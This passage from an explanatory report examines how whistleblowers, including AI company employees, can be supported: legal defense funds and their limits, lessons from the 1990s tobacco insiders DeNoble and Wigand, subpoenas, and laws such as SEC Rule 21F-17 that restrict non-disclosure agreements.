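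Lawyers must repay the fund if a case brings in money, but after a lump-sum settlement they owe at most half of their share. Suppose the fund pays $60,000 and the case settles for $150,000. A lawyer who takes the maximum one third receives $50,000 and repays $25,000, so the fund loses $35,000. It would recover the full $60,000 only if the settlement reached $360,000. A fund for people who warn about dangers that are legal would probably recover less, because many of its cases would produce no settlement.

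The National Women's Law Center's *TIME'S UP Legal Defense Fund* (2023) reports that by September 2023 the fund had supported 399 of the 562 cases whose lawyers applied (71%). The center's *TIME'S UP Legal Defense Fund & Legal Network for Gender Equity* (2026) puts the total at 458 by June 2026. The fund therefore took on about 90 cases a year at first but has taken on only about 20 a year since 2023. A lack of demand doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the center's *Applying for Funding through TIME'S UP Legal Defense Fund* warns that more lawyers apply than the fund can support. The 2026 figures give no dollar total. At the 2019 average, 458 cases would cost about $26 million, slightly more than the fund had raised by then.

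Smaller grants reach more cases. The Impact Fund, which supports civil rights and other public-interest lawsuits, has given $10 million to 800 cases over 33 years, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Its average grant of $12,500 helps with the expenses of a lawsuit but would not pay for years of a lawyer's time.

### Money from colleagues

Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee, used $100,000 from her stock options to start a fund for technology workers with the nonprofit Coworker.org. By January 2022 this Solidarity Fund had raised about $550,000, much of it from other tech workers, and had given 56 people $2,500 each, according to *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal* (Vanian, 2022). A related fund for Apple and Netflix employees had given nine people a total of $45,000. Activision Blizzard employees had collected more than $370,000 for a strike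 fund.

According to the Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Worker Funds*, stipend applicants answer four short questions and have a phone interview. A committee of tech workers reviews the applications with staff and helps decide who gets the money. Recipients can spend the stipend on legal fees, travel or a phone that their employer doesn't control. The stipend is taxable income, and each person can receive it from the tech fund only once.

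Applicants have to be working with colleagues to improve conditions in the industry. A researcher who believes that a new model could help someone build a weapon might not qualify, especially if no colleague has joined in. The $2,500 stipend would also replace less than 1% of the $300,000 in income that the employee in the earlier example loses to retaliation.

The Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Financial And Strategic Support To Fuel Workplace Activism and Organizing* reports that the fund has supported over 300 workers since it began. But its assets fell from $1.15 million in 2022 to about $293,000 in 2024, according to tax filings summarized in Grantable's *Coworker Solidarity Fund*. Its website lists all six of its worker funds as due to reopen. The tech fund takes new applications only when donations cover at least five stipends, or $12,500, so a worker dismissed while it is closed has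 to wait for more donations.

Unions have steadier income because all their members pay dues. The United Auto Workers had about $825 million in its strike fund when it struck the Detroit carmakers in 2023, and it paid strikers $500 a week. Unions can have much less money for lawsuits. The American Association of University Professors gives each of its union chapters at most $20,000 a year for litigation, and a chapter must at least match the grant, according to the AAUP's *CB Chapter Litigation Fund Grant Application Instructions*.

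### Why a professional society withdrew

Engineering societies also collect dues and could in principle run a fund. The IEEE went further than most in helping individual members but later reduced that help. After the BART case, it set up a procedure that let members who had suffered for ethical conduct ask the society to investigate and publicly support them. In 1996 its ethics committee opened a hotline for engineers with ethical problems at work, but the society's leaders suspended it the following year. IEEE rules now bar the committee that handles ethics from advising individuals. Stephen Unger, who documented the BART case and served on the ethics committee, protested in a 1999 article, "The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support".

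The managers who dismiss an engineer may belong to a society like this, which puts its members on both sides of the dispute. Pressure from members apparently also ended the California society's help in the BART case. A fund that depends on a whole profession for income may have the same problem. An independent charity is less exposed to pressure from employers, but it has to satisfy its donors.

### Who supported Frances Haugen

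Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of internal documents to regulators, Congress and the press in 2021. Her support came from several sources rather than a single fund. Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that later represented the Meta researchers, gave her free legal help and filed her complaints with the SEC. A firm led by a former White House spokesman handled her publicity in the United States.

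Politico reported that Luminate, founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, helped Haugen with press and government relations in Europe. His foundation had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before. Haugen told The New York Times that she had accepted money from groups linked to Omidyar only for travel and similar expenses. She said she could support herself because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

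Her supporters therefore covered lawyers and publicity, while her own savings covered the loss of her salary. An employee without such savings would have needed much more help. Some critics used the Omidyar connection to portray her as part of an organized campaign against Facebook. But her evidence was the company's own documents, which reporters could check regardless of who had paid for her flights. A witness with only recollections to offer would be easier to discredit this way.

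### Funds open to AI employees

AIWI lists three organizations that offer grants to AI insiders. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, runs a fund specifically for warnings about AI safety. Psst gives grants as well as running its escrow. GIJN reports that in its first case, Psst helped a Microsoft employee expose the company's AI contracts with oil producers. The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in many industries since 2017.

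AIWI's *LASST* describes a fund that covers most legal costs, including a response to a subpoena, a claim for retaliation and the fees of technical experts. Whistleblowers don't have to prove financial need, and journalists or family members who helped them can also apply. AIWI's *Psst.org* describes broader help, with fewer limits on the kind of expense. The main differences are these:

| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
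| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | US legal issues only | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Living costs | No | Yes | Yes, but not long term |
| Security and mental health care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payment before the expense | Possible, but prefers to pay afterward | Possible | Possible |

LASST prefers to pay afterward, which could be a problem for someone who has just lost a salary. Unless the fund makes an exception, that person needs a lawyer who will wait for payment. LASST also can't help with rent, so the same person might need a second grant from another organization. AIWI says the organizations may divide a case this way, and it recommends approaching one first so that fewer people learn about the disclosure.

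Neither LASST nor Psst appears to have published how much money it has for grants or how many cases it has funded. It is also unclear whether LASST's fund is still open. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, lists it as inactive, while AIWI's comparison, last changed in November 2025, lists it as available. It would be safer for anyone relying on the fund to get its commitment in writing before incurring legal fees.

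The Signals Network received 151 requests in 2024 and supported 40 people, 13 of them with money, according to its *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* (2025). In 2025 it received 556 requests and supported 79 people, or 14% of those who asked. Its budget for the year to June 2026 set aside $105,000 for whistleblower protection, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). If about a third of the 79 people needed money, as in 2024, those who did could each receive around $4,000.

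Many of these people may have needed only advice or a referral. But one retaliation case at the top of AIWI's range, $200,000, would cost almost twice the whole protection budget. The organization acknowledges that its fund came under pressure in 2025 and that it had to appeal for help.

The Signals Network's donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. An AI company could cite this to question a witness's motives, much as Facebook's defenders did with Omidyar. The Signals Network names its main supporters in its annual report, so the company would not be revealing a hidden connection.

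### How far a pool of money goes

If 500 employees each paid $50 a month into a legal defense fund, they would raise $300,000 a year. The table shows how many cases this and other amounts could support, ignoring staff costs. The middle column uses the TIME'S UP average, and the outer two use the ends of AIWI's range.

| Money available | Cases at $20,000 | Cases at $57,000 | Cases at $200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
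| $105,000 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| $300,000 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| $1 million | 50 | 17 | 5 |
| $10 million | 500 | 175 | 50 |

A dismissal can lead to two cases if the employee sues for retaliation and the company sues the employee for revealing trade secrets. If the retaliation case costs $200,000 and the trade secrets case costs $250,000, which is the limit TIME'S UP sets for defensive work, a $1 million fund can support only two such employees.

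If a company dismissed three colleagues together, as BART did in 1972 and OpenAI did in October 2026, their cases could cost $1.35 million. If they shared a lawyer and each extra client added 20% to the bill, as in the earlier example of ten colleagues, the cost would fall to $630,000. But if their interests diverged and they had to hire separate lawyers, the fund would run out.

Group dismissals can exhaust a fund even when its average costs look manageable. For example, a $1 million fund that expects an average of two $200,000 cases a year can pay for five. If cases arise independently, the chance of more than five in a year is less than 2%. If people are instead dismissed three at a time, with the same average number of cases, the chance of two or more group dismissals in a year, which would exhaust the fund, is about 14%. A fund that encourages people to speak together therefore needs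 larger reserves than one that supports unconnected individuals.

### Who joins, and how coverage changes behavior

A fund that employees pay into works like insurance and shares its problem of adverse selection, in which the people most likely to need the money are also the most likely to join. Suppose 1,000 employees have an average 1% chance of needing $100,000. If everyone joins, a contribution of $1,000 each covers the expected claims. If only the 50 most worried employees join, and each has a 10% chance of a claim, the fund collects $50,000 and can expect to owe $500,000. Raising the contribution to $10,000 would drive away the least worried of the 50 and raise the required contribution again.

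Insurers often respond with a waiting period, but an engineer who discovers a flaw in March can't wait until September for coverage. Enrolling everyone automatically, as unions do through dues, works better. It also keeps membership from revealing who expects to speak out. If only those people join a fund, its membership list is as sensitive as the list of signers of a conditional letter.

Charities avoid this problem because applicants don't pay in, but they still can't fund every applicant. They need selection criteria that exclude weak cases without excluding early warnings, which often look weak at first.

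Moral hazard means that people take more risks when someone else bears the cost. A legal defense fund is meant to encourage some extra risk-taking, because it exists to make people more willing to speak. But the effect can be harmful if an employee copies far more documents than a warning requires, or rejects a fair settlement because the fund is paying the lawyer. An employee about to lose a job for poor work might also raise a doubtful concern to get a free lawyer.

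Existing funds have rules that limit these risks. TIME'S UP reviews a claim at each stage and asks clients who can pay something to contribute. The professors' association covers no more than half of a chapter's ongoing expenses. These rules also weaken the protection, because a company that knows its opponent's funding is limited can prolong the case until the money runs out. An employee who must pay half of a $200,000 bill also still has a strong reason to stay silent.

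Free legal advice before the disclosure is a cheaper way to discourage carelessness. A lawyer can tell an employee which documents to leave alone and whether it would be safer to go first to a regulator than to a reporter. All three organizations on AIWI's list offer this advice.

### Evidence from unemployment insurance

No study has tested whether a whistleblower fund leads more people to speak up. The closest evidence comes from unemployment insurance, which also reduces the income people lose when they are fired. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether employees reported more workplace hazards after large increases in unemployment benefits.

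Employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after benefits rose. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that the extra complaints weren't mostly baseless. The effect was concentrated in companies with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely. This supports the idea that fear of retaliation had been keeping people quiet.

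Gordon Dahl and Matthew Knepper studied what happened when North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits by 50%. They measured how selective people were about filing sexual harassment charges, using the share of charges that the federal agency judged to have merit. Selectivity rose by more than 30%. Workers apparently still brought their strongest cases but kept quiet about less certain ones. The same response would be harmful in AI safety, where early warnings are often uncertain.

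These results may not carry over to highly paid researchers. In early 2022 the average unemployment benefit was $347 a week and replaced 39% of recipients' previous wages, according to The Century Foundation. California's maximum in 2025 was $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks. The total, $11,700, is about 4% of the lost income in the earlier example. The people in both studies also had an official agency to complain to and a law that forbade retaliation, and they didn't risk losing millions of dollars in equity.

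Unemployment insurance also usually excludes people who resign, and employers can contest the claims of people they dismiss. Workers whose employers contested their claims were 51% less likely to receive benefits than otherwise similar workers, according to *Why Your Boss Can Block Your Unemployment Benefits*. A mutual-aid fund could cover people who resign, and it can pay dismissed workers without asking the employer for its account.

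### Paying for a broken NDA

After the "Right to Warn" letter, one suggestion was that donors could pay the damages of employees who break their NDAs, so the public would in effect buy the information. None of the three AI organizations advertises such payments, and all three refuse to support illegal disclosures.

Indemnities would require large sums. Tesla sued Martin Tripp, a former technician who had given internal data to a reporter, and he had to pay $400,000, according to the Tech Worker Handbook. A $250,000 legal defense would bring the total to $650,000. If an employee in his position also lost $2 million of equity, the indemnity would have to cover $2.65 million, and a $10 million fund could protect only three such people. An indemnity also can't lift a court order to stop talking or keep someone convicted of stealing trade secrets out of prison.

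The donor could also be sued. In California, a company can seek damages from an outsider who knows about a contract and deliberately causes someone to break it. Federal trade-secret law treats inducing a person to breach a duty of secrecy as an improper way to obtain a secret. A donor who publicly offers to pay anyone who breaks an NDA comes close to doing both. Paying for legal advice, or for the defense of someone who has already spoken, is much safer.

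The employee may not be able to rely on the offer either. California law voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that the person knows is unlawful. It generally allows a promise made after the act, unless the act was a felony. A simple breach of contract may not count as unlawful for this purpose, but knowingly revealing a trade secret probably would.

Donors are therefore legally safest when they step in after a disclosure, which is too late to reassure an employee who is still deciding whether to make one. A fund might partly solve this by building a public record of defending people who made careful disclosures. Future whistleblowers would have no enforceable promise, but they could use that record to judge how likely the fund was to help.

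Donors also can't tell whether a secret is important enough to pay for until they have learned something about it, and telling them may breach the NDA. Asking a respected scientist to judge the information may breach it too. A lawyer could review the information in confidence and tell the donor only whether it met agreed criteria, but the donor would then have to trust the lawyer's judgment on a technical question. If payment became normal, an employee with an urgent warning might hold it back until someone agreed to pay.

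Payment can also damage a witness's credibility. US law forbids paying people for their testimony but lets them recover reasonable travel costs and the value of their lost time. Even a lawful payment lets the company's lawyers question the witness's motives in court, particularly if it came from a competitor or an investor who would profit from a fall in the share price. The payment is easier to defend if it covers only documented costs and doesn't depend on what the witness says.

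*Litigate-for-impact*, a one-off appeal to donors, used a version of this safeguard. It asked for money to cover the expenses of a lawsuit against an AI company, while the lawyer's fee would come out of any damages. The organizers promised to return any surplus donations or give them to a group supporting insiders at AI companies, so the plaintiff could not keep them.

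## Subpoenas and negotiated releases in the tobacco cases

Public officials can sometimes make it lawful for an employee to disclose information covered by an NDA, whereas donors can only pay for the consequences of a breach. A court or legislative committee can issue a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, and an NDA is not a valid reason to refuse. A legislator can also negotiate a release by pressing the employer to waive the agreement. A regulator can take a sworn statement from a willing employee, but the agreement stays in force. Officials used all of these methods with tobacco company insiders in the mid-1990s.

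### Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to set up a laboratory to study nicotine's effects on the brain. The company wanted a nicotine substitute that was equally rewarding to smokers but less harmful to the heart. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, his sworn statement for a later federal case, describes his work there with Paul Mele. They found that rats would press a lever to receive nicotine through a vein. The rats stopped when given a drug that blocked nicotine's effects in the brain, but not when given one that blocked its effects only in the rest of the body. Researchers treat this lever pressing as one sign that people may abuse a drug, although it does not prove addiction by itself.

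In July 1983, managers told DeNoble to withdraw his paper on the experiment, which a journal had accepted. The following April, the company closed the laboratory without warning and told him to kill the animals. He was told that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. After he left Philip Morris, the company refused to let him publish. In 1986 he and Mele presented some of the work at two conferences anyway, and a company lawyer wrote to him after each one. The second letter warned that "any further breach of your agreement will result in action being taken". DeNoble withdrew the paper on the lever experiment for a second time. Philip Morris had kept the paper's main finding out of print for years without having to sue, and no journal has ever published the paper.

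Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted DeNoble around February 1994, and he told them about the agreement. In March he met the staff of Henry Waxman, a California congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on health and the environment. Waxman released copies of the 1983 study at a news conference on March 31. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that it had found nicotine to be addictive or had suppressed the results.

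On April 14, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified before Waxman's subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Philip Morris then released DeNoble and Mele from their agreements at the subcommittee's request, and they testified on April 28. The company had little to gain by refusing, because it would have had a hard time denying that it suppressed the research while forbidding the two researchers to discuss it, and the subcommittee could have subpoenaed them anyway.

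DeNoble later gave the FDA a sworn statement, advised Vice President Al Gore's office and testified in smokers' lawsuits. This suggests the release, in practice, let him do more than speak at one hearing.

### Jeffrey Wigand and CBS

Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest US tobacco company, paid Jeffrey Wigand about $300,000 a year to run its research until it fired him in March 1993. His severance package included health insurance, which he needed because one of his daughters required expensive daily care. Months later the company sued him for discussing the package with a colleague and cut off the insurance. It restored the coverage only after he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement, according to a CBS transcript reproduced in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed* (Lautenberg, 1996).

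The company's control over the insurance also affected what Wigand said under oath. A Justice Department lawyer questioned him about cigarettes and fires while he was still receiving severance. According to Brenner (1996), in *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, Wigand testified that a safe cigarette was impossible and that he knew of no fraud by the company. He later said he had followed the company lawyers' advice. Brown & Williamson used the testimony to attack his credibility when he changed his account.

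Wigand first helped outsiders in private. He explained another company's documents to Lowell Bergman, a producer at the CBS program *60 Minutes*, for about $1,000 a day. Word got out that he was talking to CBS, and an FDA agent called and asked for his help, according to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*. The FDA agreed to protect his identity. His advice may have helped the agency request particular documents from Brown & Williamson, which made it harder for the company to hide the important ones among truckloads of paper.

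CBS recorded an interview with Wigand about Brown & Williamson in August 1995. In September, the network's general counsel warned that broadcasting it could expose CBS to a claim of tortious interference for inducing him to break his contract. Showing that Wigand had told the truth would not necessarily have defeated the claim, because the dispute would have been about his contract.

Brown & Williamson had not threatened to sue CBS, but the potential damages were enormous. In the 1980s a similar claim by the oil company Pennzoil had driven Texaco into bankruptcy. CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, had testified in that case, but he denied that it influenced CBS's decision. His family controlled the tobacco company Lorillard. CBS was also negotiating its own sale, and Brenner reports speculation that this influenced the decision.

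In November CBS broadcast the story without the interview. A newspaper revealed Wigand's identity anyway, and Brown & Williamson sued him for talking to the network. CBS agreed to pay any costs he faced, according to History on Trial, a Lehigh University archive that summarizes an NPR report of November 21, 1995. The agreement could not free him from a court order that the company had obtained in Kentucky.

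### The Mississippi deposition

Mississippi was suing the tobacco industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and its attorney general, Michael Moore, wanted Wigand to testify. Courts in two states then gave conflicting rulings:

- A Kentucky judge ordered Wigand not to disclose company information.
- A Mississippi judge ruled that the Kentucky court had no authority in Mississippi, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995).
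- On November 29, 1995, Wigand traveled to Pascagoula, Mississippi, to give a deposition (sworn testimony before trial). One of his lawyers warned that he could go to jail when he returned to Kentucky. He hesitated, arrived very late and testified.
- Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld the order against him that same day, and Brown & Williamson sought to have him held in contempt of court.
- In early December, Kentucky's Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered his appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995).

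Brenner describes Wigand as still under a Kentucky restraining order in late January, so the suspension may have been partial or temporary. In March a federal judge allowed him to testify before a grand jury without telling Brown & Williamson first.

The deposition was sealed, but The Wall Street Journal obtained it and published an excerpt on January 26, 1996. CBS broadcast its interview with Wigand nine days later. Correspondent Mike Wallace explained that the deposition repeated many of the charges Wigand had made to CBS in August. Brown & Williamson could still sue, but it would have had a harder time blaming CBS for revealing information that a newspaper had already published.

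### Why compelled testimony is safer than an interview

Brown & Williamson's lawsuit relied on the fact that Wigand chose to give CBS an interview. A subpoenaed witness is legally required to answer, even if a private contract forbids it. A judge can also hear the company's objections and seal any trade secrets, whereas someone who talks to a reporter has to decide alone what is safe to reveal.

In 1998 the US Supreme Court considered a similar conflict between two states in *Baker v. General Motors Corp*. Ronald Elwell, a former General Motors engineering analyst, had settled a dispute with the company in Michigan. The settlement included a court order that barred him from testifying against GM without its consent. But GM had also promised not to take action against him for testimony he gave under subpoena.

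A Missouri family whose mother had died in a vehicle fire then subpoenaed Elwell. GM argued that the Michigan order barred his testimony. The court held that he could testify, because Michigan could not control which witnesses a Missouri court heard in a case brought by people outside the Michigan dispute. Scalia (1998) wrote separately that Missouri had no more duty to enforce the order by silencing Elwell than by punishing him for contempt.

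That decision came too late to help Wigand, and it would not have removed all of his risk. It allows a court in another state to hear a witness, but the court that issued the original order may still try to punish the witness when he or she returns home.

A subpoena covers only the testimony or documents it demands, so a witness who repeats the same facts to a reporter may still breach the NDA. Many agreements, including OpenAI's 2024 exit terms, require an employee to tell the company about a subpoena, which gives the company time to ask a judge to block the testimony. This is why the federal order that let Wigand testify without notice was valuable.

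An employee who wants to testify can ask for a subpoena instead of volunteering. Jeffrey Wigand "was compelled to give" his deposition, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand*, but he was also cooperating with the state of Mississippi. His lawyer, Richard Scruggs, was the state's lead lawyer in the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. A company can use such cooperation to argue that the witness volunteered. Brown & Williamson accused Wigand of secretly selling himself as an expert witness, the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1995) reported.

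Congress can also compel testimony, but testifying at a hearing does not release a witness from the rest of an NDA. A statute can make some NDA terms unenforceable for everyone.

### Three sworn statements to the FDA

Former FDA commissioner Kessler (2004) explained in *Written Direct Testimony* that the agency could regulate nicotine as a drug only if it showed that cigarette companies "intended" nicotine to affect the body. Independent scientists could demonstrate nicotine's effects, but insiders were better placed to describe the companies' intent.

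In March 1996 the FDA published sworn statements from three former Philip Morris employees. Ian Uydess, a scientist who had worked there for 11 years, said the company "routinely targeted and adjusted" nicotine levels, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Tobacco Execs*. Another was William Farone, a former research director who, according to The Washington Post Magazine (1999), had been quietly helping the agency for months when he watched the 1994 hearing. He had thought his information was uncontroversial until he heard the executives deny it under oath.

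According to The Virginian-Pilot, the FDA reopened public comment on its proposed rules for 30 days because of the statements, and Philip Morris responded with advertisements. That August the agency formally concluded that cigarettes were devices for delivering nicotine. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the FDA authority over cigarettes, and Congress granted that authority in 2009.

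The FDA published the three statements together, which gave the former employees some of the benefits of an information escrow. None of them had to appear alone or recruit the others. But the FDA had not promised to wait for a fixed number of statements, and giving one did not release anyone from an NDA. Wigand and Uydess were also careful not to look as if they were coordinating. When they saw each other at breakfast in a New York hotel, they nodded but avoided a direct conversation.

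### Merrell Williams and the stolen documents

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. A court ordered him to return everything he had taken, but he kept copies and showed them to Scruggs in 1994. Scruggs recalled in Frontline's *Richard Scruggs* that he told Williams, "These guys are toast." Scruggs and Moore flew the documents to Washington and gave them to Waxman, who by Scruggs's account stepped back as if they were radioactive.

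Williams had much less legal protection than the scientists. DeNoble needed the consent of an employer that was defending itself in public, whereas Williams had broken a duty to his law firm's client, defied a court order and exposed himself to claims that he had violated attorney-client privilege. In May 1994 he failed to appear for a court-ordered deposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994).

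Brown & Williamson sought subpoenas to make members of Congress identify who had given them the documents, and the members resisted on constitutional grounds, according to Legal Newsline. The Constitution shields legislators from outside questioning about their legislative work, but it gives no such immunity to the person who supplies them with documents. The company sued both Williams and Scruggs.

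Scruggs bought Williams a house and a 30-foot sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). Fortune (2008) reported that Scruggs had admitted buying the house and making about $2 million in other payments. Scruggs described the help as loans he hoped to recover. At a deposition, a company lawyer pressed Williams on why anyone would give him so much.

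The payments damaged Williams' credibility more than the documents'. The University of California put the documents online in July 1995 after defeating a lawsuit by Brown & Williamson, so anyone could read the company's words without relying on Williams. The documents also supported Wigand, who had never seen many of them while he ran the company's research.

### What lowered the cost for Wigand

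DeNoble and Mele benefited mainly from their release. Mississippi had not yet sued the industry, and Philip Morris could no longer fire them because they had left ten years earlier. Their main remaining fear was being sued, which the release addressed.

Wigand needed much more help, and most of it came through the states' litigation, which gave him a court that wanted his testimony and lawyers with a reason to defend him. Scruggs represented him for free and paid other lawyers to defend him in Kentucky. The litigation also gave the states something to bargain with. Frontline's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* reports that the industry's wider agreement with the states on June 20, 1997, freed him from its lawsuits. By then he had been fighting Brown & Williamson's second suit for about 19 months.

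The lawyers' financial stake explains much of this generosity. Under a normal contingency fee, Scruggs could have made more than $1 billion from the tobacco cases, although he agreed to let a panel of judges decide his fees. The modern legal defense funds open to AI employees have no comparable source of money. Scruggs's stake also created a possible conflict of interest, because a deposition that helped Mississippi could have sent Wigand to jail in Kentucky. Wigand had another lawyer, Ephraim Margolin, who could advise him on that risk, but at one point Wigand complained that his five sets of lawyers could not agree on a strategy.

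Publicity both helped and hurt Wigand. Brown & Williamson's investigators compiled a 500-page dossier of allegations against him, including shoplifting, spousal abuse and fraud. The Wall Street Journal checked the allegations and found "scant evidence" for many of them, which shifted attention to the company's conduct. The Justice Department investigated possible witness intimidation, and Mississippi tried to question the publicist who had helped spread the dossier. But reporters also examined Wigand's marriage and his drinking.

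A court or settlement could not restore much of what he had lost. By June 1997 his marriage had ended, and he was earning $30,000 a year as a schoolteacher with no prospect of another senior research job. He had received death threats, and someone had left a bullet in his family's mailbox. In July 1996 company lawyers began questioning him in the Brown & Williamson Tower, in a session that could last up to five days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Case Marked by Series of Sound Bites*. The attacks on his credibility continued after the settlement. In 1999 a company lawyer wanted to bring up payments he had received from a plaintiffs' lawyer, The Clarion-Ledger (1999) reported.

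The earlier formula shows why a subpoena alone may not be enough. The anonymous employee in that example faced an expected cost of $632,500, which included a one in four chance of incurring $150,000 in damages and defense costs. A subpoena that removed those damages and defense costs would therefore reduce the expected cost by only $37,500. Testifying by name would also raise the chance of identification from 50% to 100%. If the chance of retaliation stayed at 50%, the expected cost would rise to $1.17 million.

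| Situation | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Speaks anonymously without a subpoena | $632,500 |
| Testifies by name, with no damages or defense costs | $1,170,000 |
| Testifies by name, and a release also protects equity | $170,000 |

An employee could expect to lose less by testifying under subpoena than by speaking anonymously only if the chance of retaliation fell below about 27%. The chance could be that low, since punishing a witness can be a crime. But an employee with valuable equity would do better to seek a release that explicitly protects that equity.

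### An open inquiry and a name to call

A subpoena requires an official proceeding, and the official has to know whom to question. Scruggs and his colleagues spent more than a year looking for a tobacco insider before they met Wigand. The FDA found Wigand only after word spread that he was helping CBS. DeNoble was easier to identify because he had spoken at conferences and sent a draft of his withdrawn paper to a scientist outside the company.

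The official also has to want the testimony. Waxman lost his chairmanship when Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections. By February 1996, Thomas Bliley chaired the relevant committee. He represented Richmond, where Philip Morris had its research center. According to Lautenberg, Bliley had indicated that the committee would not allow hearings on the latest tobacco allegations. Wigand could still testify in court because Mississippi had its own case.

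An employee who knows of a danger that nobody is investigating has to persuade an official to open an inquiry. That first conversation may breach the employee's NDA because no subpoena or release covers it yet.

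## Laws that limit non-disclosure agreements

A statute can protect an employee's first conversation with an official, before anyone has opened an inquiry. Some statutes do this by making a confidentiality clause unenforceable against an employee who has made a protected disclosure. Others penalize the employer for imposing such a clause, even if no employee has tried to disclose anything.

The kind of law that applies may not matter to an employee who has already spoken, because the non-disclosure clause should be unenforceable either way. But an employee who is still deciding whether to speak has a contract that forbids it, and may not know that a statute would make that clause unenforceable.

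Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), asked four federal agencies and six organizations with whistleblowing experience about this problem. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) reports that most specialists at these organizations thought unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage disclosures, partly because employees may not know that courts would probably refuse to enforce such agreements.

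Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, had seen some people refuse to help the agency or limit what they said because of an NDA. Others cooperated only after telling the company under investigation, as their NDA required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. GAO did not try to count the people who stayed silent, so its evidence shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

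The earlier example of a single employee included $150,000 for damages and defense costs. Suppose the defense costs $100,000 of that. A law that voids the clause saves the employee the $50,000 in damages, but the employee still has to pay a lawyer to invoke it. If the law keeps the clause out of the contract, the company has no breach to sue over, which could save the full $150,000. With a one in four chance of retaliation, the expected savings are $12,500 if the law voids the clause and $37,500 if it keeps the clause out of the contract.

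Two hypothetical cases help show what each law covers. In one, an engineer tells a regulator that an AI company has broken the law. In the other, the engineer tells a journalist, or an outside evaluator of AI models, about a practice that is dangerous but legal.

### The SEC penalizes the clause itself

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

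The SEC doesn't have to show that a clause silenced anyone. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. It had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee who had stayed silent because of the statement.

The rule also covers terms that let employees report misconduct but make them give up any whistleblower award. In 2016 BlueLinx, a building-products distributor, paid $265,000, partly because its severance agreements included such a term. In 2023 Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 over a similar waiver. Monolith was privately held, so the rule can apply to private AI companies too.

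By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 actions over efforts to impede reporting, according to GAO, including a record 11 in fiscal 2024. J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty, $18 million, over agreements it had asked clients, not employees, to sign. Settlements in these cases have often required companies to tell former employees that they are free to contact the SEC, which helps people who would never have asked a lawyer.

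The FTC has only published statements that clauses blocking its investigations are unenforceable. It told GAO that it could act if such a clause broke a law it enforces, but it has no statute that protects its informants from retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates retaliation under more than 20 federal laws, won't close a case if the settlement restricts future reports to the government.

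The SEC can fine a company for retaliation but can't reverse a dismissal. The employee has to sue for reinstatement and double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this right belongs only to people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who raises a securities violation with a manager and is fired before contacting the SEC has to rely on some other law.

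### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024 lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements:

- prohibited disparagement without an exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities;
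- made employees waive whistleblower awards.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

The complaint covered several kinds of agreement, and OpenAI's 2024 exit release let signers give information to agencies. But the release also required them to give up any whistleblower award. The complaint looks strong on this point because the SEC had penalized other companies for the same requirement.

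No SEC action against OpenAI over these agreements appears to have become public in the nearly two and a half years since. The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have investigated the complaint and closed the matter, or it may never have investigated. Employees of other AI companies therefore have no ruling that shows how the rule applies to terms like OpenAI's.

### Trade secrets told in confidence

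Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code gives contractors and consultants, as well as employees, immunity from trade-secret liability when they confidentially report lawbreaking. It also lets someone who sues over retaliation use a trade secret in the case if the court filings stay sealed.

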